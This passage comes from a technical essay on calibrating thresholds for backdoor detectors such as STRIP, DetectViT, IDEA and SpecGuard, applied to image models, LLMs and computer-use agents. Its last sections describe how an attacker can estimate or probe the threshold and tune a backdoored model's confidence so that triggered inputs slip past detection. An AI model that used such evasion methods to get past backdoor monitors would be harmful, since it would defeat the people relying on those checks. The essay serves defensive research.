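The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration inputs and the new clean input are equally likely to occur in any order. A calibration set from another camera or season breaks this condition. Using the same images for calibration and as overlays can also break it, because some calibration images get blended with themselves, which never happens to a new input. Keeping the two sets separate is safer.

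#### How far the real rate can stray

The guarantee covers the average over many possible calibration sets, but a defender has only one. Suppose the threshold is the lowest of 100 clean scores. The real FRR exceeds $x$ only if none of those 100 scores fell among the lowest $x$ of all clean scores, which has probability $(1-x)^{100}$. For $x$ = 3%, this is just under 5%, so in about one calibration out of 20, a defender who aimed for an FRR of 1% gets 3% or more.

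Larger calibration sets reduce this spread:

| Clean inputs | Threshold | Average FRR | FRR exceeded in one calibration out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | lowest score | 1% | 3.0% |
| 999 | 10th lowest | 1% | 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 100th lowest | 1% | 1.2% |

For traffic signs, Gao and colleagues note that the FRR and the FAR are both 0% if the user sets the threshold at the lowest clean score. The FRR has to be zero because they measure it on the same images that set the threshold. By the same arithmetic, the expected FRR on new images is about 0.05% with 2,000 clean images, which is still very good.

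A defender who wants the FRR limit to hold in most calibrations can use a lower-ranked clean score as the threshold. With 299 clean inputs and the lowest score as the threshold, the FRR is at most 1% in 95% of calibrations.

Xian and colleagues offer a guarantee of this second type, but pay much more for it. In STRIP's terms, their rule places the threshold at the quantile

$$\alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

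of the clean scores, where $\delta$ is the share of calibrations in which the guarantee may fail. They use 1,000 clean inputs. With $\delta$ = 5%, the term under the root takes away 4.3 percentage points, so someone who asks for an FRR of 5% gets a threshold that flags only about 0.7% of the calibration set. For an FRR of 1%, the guarantee would need more than 18,000 clean inputs. The correction is so large because it covers the error at every possible threshold at once, while a defender uses only one.

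When the correction exceeds $\alpha$, their rule uses the most extreme calibration score as the threshold. By the formula above, setting the threshold at the lowest of 1,000 clean scores keeps the FRR below 0.3% in 95% of calibrations. However, this threshold is lower than the defender asked for, so the detector may miss more triggers.

These guarantees hold for any score, including a useless one. In Xian and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC was 1.0 for *BadNets* and 0.39 for the warping trigger WaNet, yet a defender could guarantee the same FRR in both cases. The score Xian and colleagues propose, which uses the distance between the input's internal representation and those of clean inputs instead of entropy, reached 0.93 on WaNet.

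#### Ties

The argument about ranks assumes that no two inputs have the same score, which is false when the score has few possible values. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou et al., 2026) tested SCALE-UP on computer-use agents and found that it never raised an alarm. So many clean inputs had the most suspicious possible score that the threshold equalled that score, and no input could score beyond it. Flagging inputs that scored exactly at the threshold would have produced too many false alarms.

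STRIP's entropies rarely tie, but they can if a service rounds the probabilities it returns. If the model is also very confident, more than 1% of clean inputs might have an entropy of exactly zero. The threshold would then be zero, and a rule that flags only scores below the threshold would flag nothing, as with the negative threshold on MNIST.

### How recent detectors set theirs

Recent detectors use both approaches, though mostly for scores other than prediction entropy. How their thresholds are chosen is still relevant to STRIP, because the statistics are the same whatever the score measures.

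DetectViT, a vision-transformer detector that compares attention heads, uses a version of STRIP's normal-distribution rule, although neither of its two scores is an entropy of the model's predictions. Huang and colleagues set each threshold three standard deviations above the mean score of 64 or 128 clean images. They note that under a normal distribution, less than 0.15% of clean inputs would score above that threshold. A defender who counted the clean images above the threshold, instead of fitting a normal distribution, would need at least 666 images to support a rate that low.

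They also took the calibration images from unrelated public datasets, because a defender may have no clean examples from the task itself. The table shows the share of clean inputs that DetectViT flagged on four models, with 128 calibration images.

| Calibration images | Caltech-101 classifier | Tiny ImageNet classifier | CLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals (default) | 1.58% | 5.94% | 0.17% | 3.00% |
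| Food | 9.39% | 11.81% | 8.52% | 2.95% |
| Pets | 2.94% | 5.78% | 6.91% | 3.26% |
| Flowers | 3.80% | 3.66% | 5.63% | 5.84% |
| Everyday objects | 1.92% | 13.73% | 2.65% | 0.16% |

Two scores at 0.15% each should give a total false alarm rate of no more than 0.3%. Only two of these 20 results are that low. With 64 food photographs, the rate on the Tiny ImageNet classifier reached 20.33%. The detection rates hardly changed with the source of the calibration images, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of calibration data. I think the false alarm rates show the opposite. The images don't resemble what the model receives in use, and the tail may not be normal, so there is no real basis for expecting the intended rate.

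IDEA is a better example to follow. It checks agents that read a screenshot and an instruction and then click something. Its score, which is not an entropy, measures how little the agent's internal state changes when the instruction changes, and how much that state changes when the detector blurs part of the screen. Kou and colleagues use the counting rule with a target of 1%, repeat the whole procedure with 20 random divisions of the data, and report confidence intervals.

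Over the 20 divisions, IDEA flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of clean steps, depending on the attack. The worst single division gave 7 false alarms in 298 steps, or 2.3%. This is expected from the arithmetic above for calibration sets of a few hundred inputs. Kou and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't limit the false-alarm rate of any one calibration.

They also noticed that screenshots from the same app resemble each other. When they resampled whole apps instead of single steps, the upper end of the confidence interval rose above 1% for three of the five attacks. STRIP would have the same problem with video, because a thousand frames of one street contain much less information about clean scores than a thousand photographs of different streets.

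IDEA caught fewer inputs with a faint full-screen trigger as the calibration set shrank: 89.8% with about 600 clean steps, 88.3% with 400 and 71.5% with 200. It uses about half of the set to adjust its score and the other half to place the threshold. A set of 100 leaves only 50 steps for the threshold, so the lowest FRR the rule can guarantee is 1 in 51, or nearly 2%.

BEAT's score is a distance between answers, again not an entropy, and Yi and colleagues treat its threshold as a setting that defenders can adjust to balance false alarms against missed triggers. A defender might set it at the 95th percentile of the scores from 100 clean inputs. The false alarm rate would then be about 5% on average, but 9% or more in one calibration out of 20.

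#### When the kind of input changes

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) shows how a threshold can go out of date while the detector keeps working. Many services speed up a large language model with a small one that drafts a few tokens ahead. The large model accepts the tokens that are consistent with its own predictions and replaces the rest. SpecGuard records the share of drafted tokens accepted, rather than an entropy. A backdoor makes the large model's output differ from the small model's predictions, so this share drops.

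The clean acceptance rate depends on the task. It differed substantially across the ordinary chats, school maths problems, programming tasks and news summarisation tasks that Wen and colleagues mixed together. A single shared score still separated clean from triggered queries, with an AUROC of 0.969, but a threshold calibrated on maths problems may not give the same FRR on news articles. They therefore recommend rolling calibration, in which the service keeps updating the threshold from recent traffic.

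Rolling calibration is risky for STRIP because nobody has checked that recent traffic is clean. Suppose the threshold is the tenth lowest of the last 999 scores. If ten triggered inputs from an attacker have the lowest scores in that window, the threshold falls to the highest of the ten. Later triggered inputs with slightly higher scores then pass.

Leaving flagged inputs out of the window creates the opposite problem. Each update removes the lowest 1% of clean scores, so the next threshold is slightly higher and flags more inputs. After ten complete updates, the FRR would rise from 1% to nearly 10%. A defender can avoid both problems by having people check a sample of recent inputs, both flagged and unflagged, and calibrating only on those.

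### Tuning the score on clean data

The threshold is specific to one setup. If the defender changes the number of copies, the blending strength, the overlays or the model, the clean scores change and the old threshold no longer gives the intended FRR.

An invented example shows this for the number of copies $N$. Suppose clean inputs average 0.97 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.25 from real differences between inputs and 1 between copies of the same input. With 100 copies, the variance formula given earlier puts the standard deviation of the scores at 0.27, and STRIP's rule sets the threshold at 0.34 for an FRR of 1%. With ten copies, the standard deviation is 0.40 and the threshold for the same FRR is 0.03. A defender who switched from 100 copies to ten to save time but kept the old threshold would flag about 6% of clean inputs.

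The example also shows why extra copies can be worth the added computation, since a threshold of 0.03 is almost useless against a trigger that sometimes fails. To be caught, a trigger needs a survival rate of at least $1-\tau/\mu$. Under STRIP's rule this equals $z\sigma/\mu$, so a defender can compare setups by dividing the standard deviation of the clean scores by their mean, with a lower ratio being better. In the example, the required survival rate is 0.97 with ten copies and 0.65 with 100. Using 1,000 copies would lower it only to 0.60.

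The same ratio is of limited help in choosing the blend strength. A stronger overlay raises the mean of the clean scores, but it also covers more of the trigger, and clean data can't show how often an unknown trigger survives. A defender who looked only at clean scores would therefore tend to choose too strong a blend. It seems sensible to use the weakest blend beyond which the ratio barely improves.

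#### One threshold per class

Clean inputs of some classes score lower than others, so a single threshold causes more false alarms in those classes. With two equally common classes, an overall FRR of 1% could mean 0.1% in one and 1.9% in the other. A defender can instead set a separate threshold for each predicted class.

This takes far more clean data. For the 43 classes of German traffic signs, an FRR of 1% requires 99 clean images per class, or 4,257 in total. An FRR of 0.1% requires 42,957, and the whole dataset has about 52,000.

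Setting a separate threshold for each class can help or hurt detection, depending on the class the attacker targets. The model assigns all successful triggered inputs to that class, so only its threshold affects whether they are detected. If clean inputs of the class score high, its threshold is higher than the shared one and catches more triggered inputs; if they score low, it catches fewer. An attacker who can choose among several useful classes would therefore pick one whose clean inputs score low.

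The choice of target class seems to matter little for strong triggers. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 model, each with a different target class. At an FRR of 0.5%, the worst FAR was 0.1%, for the class "airplane".

#### When to recalibrate

A new version of the model needs a new threshold even if the task stays the same. Gao and colleagues' five CIFAR-10 models with faint triggers had the same design, but at the same FRR the highest threshold was more than twice the lowest.

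Between updates, the defender can monitor the share of inputs that STRIP flags. If the threshold is right for an FRR of 1% and triggered inputs are rare, STRIP should flag about 100 of every 10,000 inputs, give or take 20. A count of 150 means that something has changed, which could be the inputs or an attack. The predicted labels help to distinguish the two, because successful triggered inputs with the same target all get the same label.

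#### Known attacks as a guide

A defender could also plant a few published triggers in a test model and choose the settings that catch them best. This helps find blunders, such as a blend so strong that it erases every trigger, but it gives a poor estimate of the FAR because the settings were chosen to suit those attacks.

Kou and colleagues' tests show that such a choice can go badly wrong. They compared the full IDEA score with a simpler one that measures only the effect of blurring part of the screen. On four of their five attacks, the simpler score caught an average of 97.6% of triggered inputs, against 97.4% for the full score. Someone who had seen only those four attacks would have chosen the simpler score, but on the fifth it caught only 43.5%, while the full score caught 96.2%.

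They chose the form of the full score after seeing results on all five attacks, so they also tested it on two new backdoored models. It detected 97.5% of triggered inputs on the first and 88.3% on the second. One rival score did better on the first model and another did better on the second, but neither did well on both.

### Why AUROC says little about the threshold

Many papers report AUROC, which averages performance over all thresholds, instead of choosing one. But a defender has to pick a threshold, usually one with an FRR of 1% or less, and two detectors with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at that FRR.

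Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.9 can catch very different shares of triggered inputs at an FRR of 1%. If detector A scores 90% of triggered inputs below every clean input and the other 10% above every clean input, it catches 90% of the triggered inputs. If detector B scores every triggered input above 10% of clean inputs and below the other 90%, it catches none.

Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can detect very different shares of triggered inputs at a low FRR. When Kou and colleagues used only the distance of the agent's internal state from its normal range, the AUROC on one attack was 0.989, but the measure detected only 53.2% of triggered inputs at an FRR of 1% and 27.6% at 0.5%. On the same attack, IDEA had an AUROC of 0.991 and detected 96.2% and 70.2% at the same FRRs.

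*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both AUROC and the detection rate at an FRR of 5%. The attacks it studies use an image trigger to make a model change its conclusion partway through its written reasoning. The paper's detector compares the entropy of a stretch of reasoning with how far that stretch changes the model's answer, so its score depends partly on entropy. The table gives results for three simpler detectors on one of the attacks.

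| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 5% FRR |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first token | 0.904 | 73.1% |
| Perplexity of the written reasoning | 0.859 | 16.6% |
| STRIP | 0.851 | 63.4% |

STRIP has the lowest AUROC of the detectors compared, but at a usable threshold it catches nearly four times as many triggered inputs as the detector with the next-lowest AUROC.

Even an FRR of 5% is a lenient limit. Zhang and colleagues set their detector's threshold from 50 clean examples, which is too few for the counting rule to guarantee an FRR below 2%. SpecGuard's AUROC was between 0.929 and 0.974 on its four main attacks, but to catch 95% of triggered queries it had to flag 3.3% to 9.7% of clean ones.

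### When triggered inputs are rare

Even with a low FRR, nearly all alarms can be false when triggered inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, the FRR is 1%, and STRIP detects every triggered input. A million inputs then include 100 triggered ones, which all raise an alarm, and 999,900 clean ones, of which 9,999 raise an alarm. Only 100 of the 10,099 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

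In general, if $p$ is the share of inputs that carry a trigger, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{p\,(1-\text{FAR})}{p\,(1-\text{FAR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FRR}}$$

In the example, only a lower FRR can raise the share of alarms that are real, because the FAR is already zero. At an FRR of 0.1%, about 9% of the alarms are real, and at 0.01% about half are. The counting rule needs 9,999 clean inputs to guarantee an FRR of 0.01%. The threshold would also be so low that STRIP would catch only the strongest triggers.

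Most users fare worse than this, because most models have no backdoor and all of their alarms are false. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence against a model. At an FRR of 1%, an alarm multiplies the odds that the input carries a trigger by at most 100, so odds of 1 to 10,000 would rise to no more than 1 to 100.

The acceptable FRR depends on what an alarm leads to. An FRR of 1% may be tolerable at an automatic gate if a flagged photograph sends the traveller to an officer. The same rate is dangerous in a car that brakes at every alarm, because it would brake for one clean traffic sign in a hundred.

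Running STRIP again on flagged inputs with new overlays removes only some false alarms. It helps when the first overlays happened to leave a clean image's prediction unchanged, but clean images that are easy to recognise score low every time. In the invented example with 100 copies, real differences between inputs account for 86% of the variance in clean scores, so a second run would flag most of the false alarms again.

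The labels of flagged inputs are more informative when many inputs are flagged. If the 9,999 false alarms were spread evenly over 43 traffic signs, each sign would have about 233, and 100 real alarms for one sign would raise its count to about 333. The excess would stand out to a defender who knew from the calibration set how many false alarms each sign normally gets. But it would show only that the model probably has a backdoor, and only after most of the triggered inputs had arrived. This method would also miss an attacker who uses the trigger only once.

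### An attacker who knows the threshold

A defender can't expect the threshold to stay secret. STRIP is public, an FRR of 1% is a common choice, and whoever supplied the model can run STRIP on it with clean data of the same kind. The resulting threshold will be close to the defender's, though not identical, because the two calibration sets differ.

For STRIP's normal rule, the uncertainty in the threshold is roughly

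$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+z^2/2}{n}}$$

For the CIFAR-10 model with the small trigger and a defender with 100 clean images, this is about 0.06 bits around a threshold of 0.28. An attacker whose triggered inputs score above 0.40 can therefore be fairly sure that the inputs will pass, even without seeing the defender's data.

Even an attacker who only uses the service can learn about the threshold if rejections are visible. With a copy of the model, the attacker can calculate the scores of some clean images, submit them, and see which get through. This is harder if the service rejects inputs without giving a reason, or sends them to a person for review without telling the sender. If the service draws new overlays for every check, the attacker can't predict a score exactly, but scores averaged over 100 perturbed copies vary little.

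Knowing the threshold is useful only to attackers who can move their scores past it, and the evidence on how much this weakens the attack is mixed. Huang and colleagues trained backdoors to avoid DetectViT's alarms and found that the attacks became much less effective. They describe DetectViT's signals as fingerprints that an attacker can't suppress without destroying the attack. On the LLaVA model, the success rate fell from 99% to 35%, but DetectViT caught none of the triggered inputs, so 35% of them succeeded undetected. By Riaz and Yu's argument, that is enough for an attacker who needs only one success.

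Wen and colleagues similarly claim that no attacker in their tests of SpecGuard achieved both high success and low detectability, but one row of their results looks like a counterexample. An attacker who trained against the exact small model used by the service kept a success rate of 92%, while SpecGuard's AUROC fell to 0.557, little better than guessing. Only slightly more pressure to avoid detection cut the success rate to 23%, but an attacker can try many versions in private and release the best one.

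An attacker can evade STRIP by slightly lowering the model's confidence in the attacker's class. A probability of 0.97 for that class on every copy puts the CIFAR-10 score just above the threshold, though within the margin of error. At 0.95 the score is 0.44, safely above the threshold. The defender could then accept an FRR of 5%, which would raise the threshold to about 0.48 and catch the trigger again, but would produce five times as many false alarms. The attacker would then need to lower the probability to 0.94.
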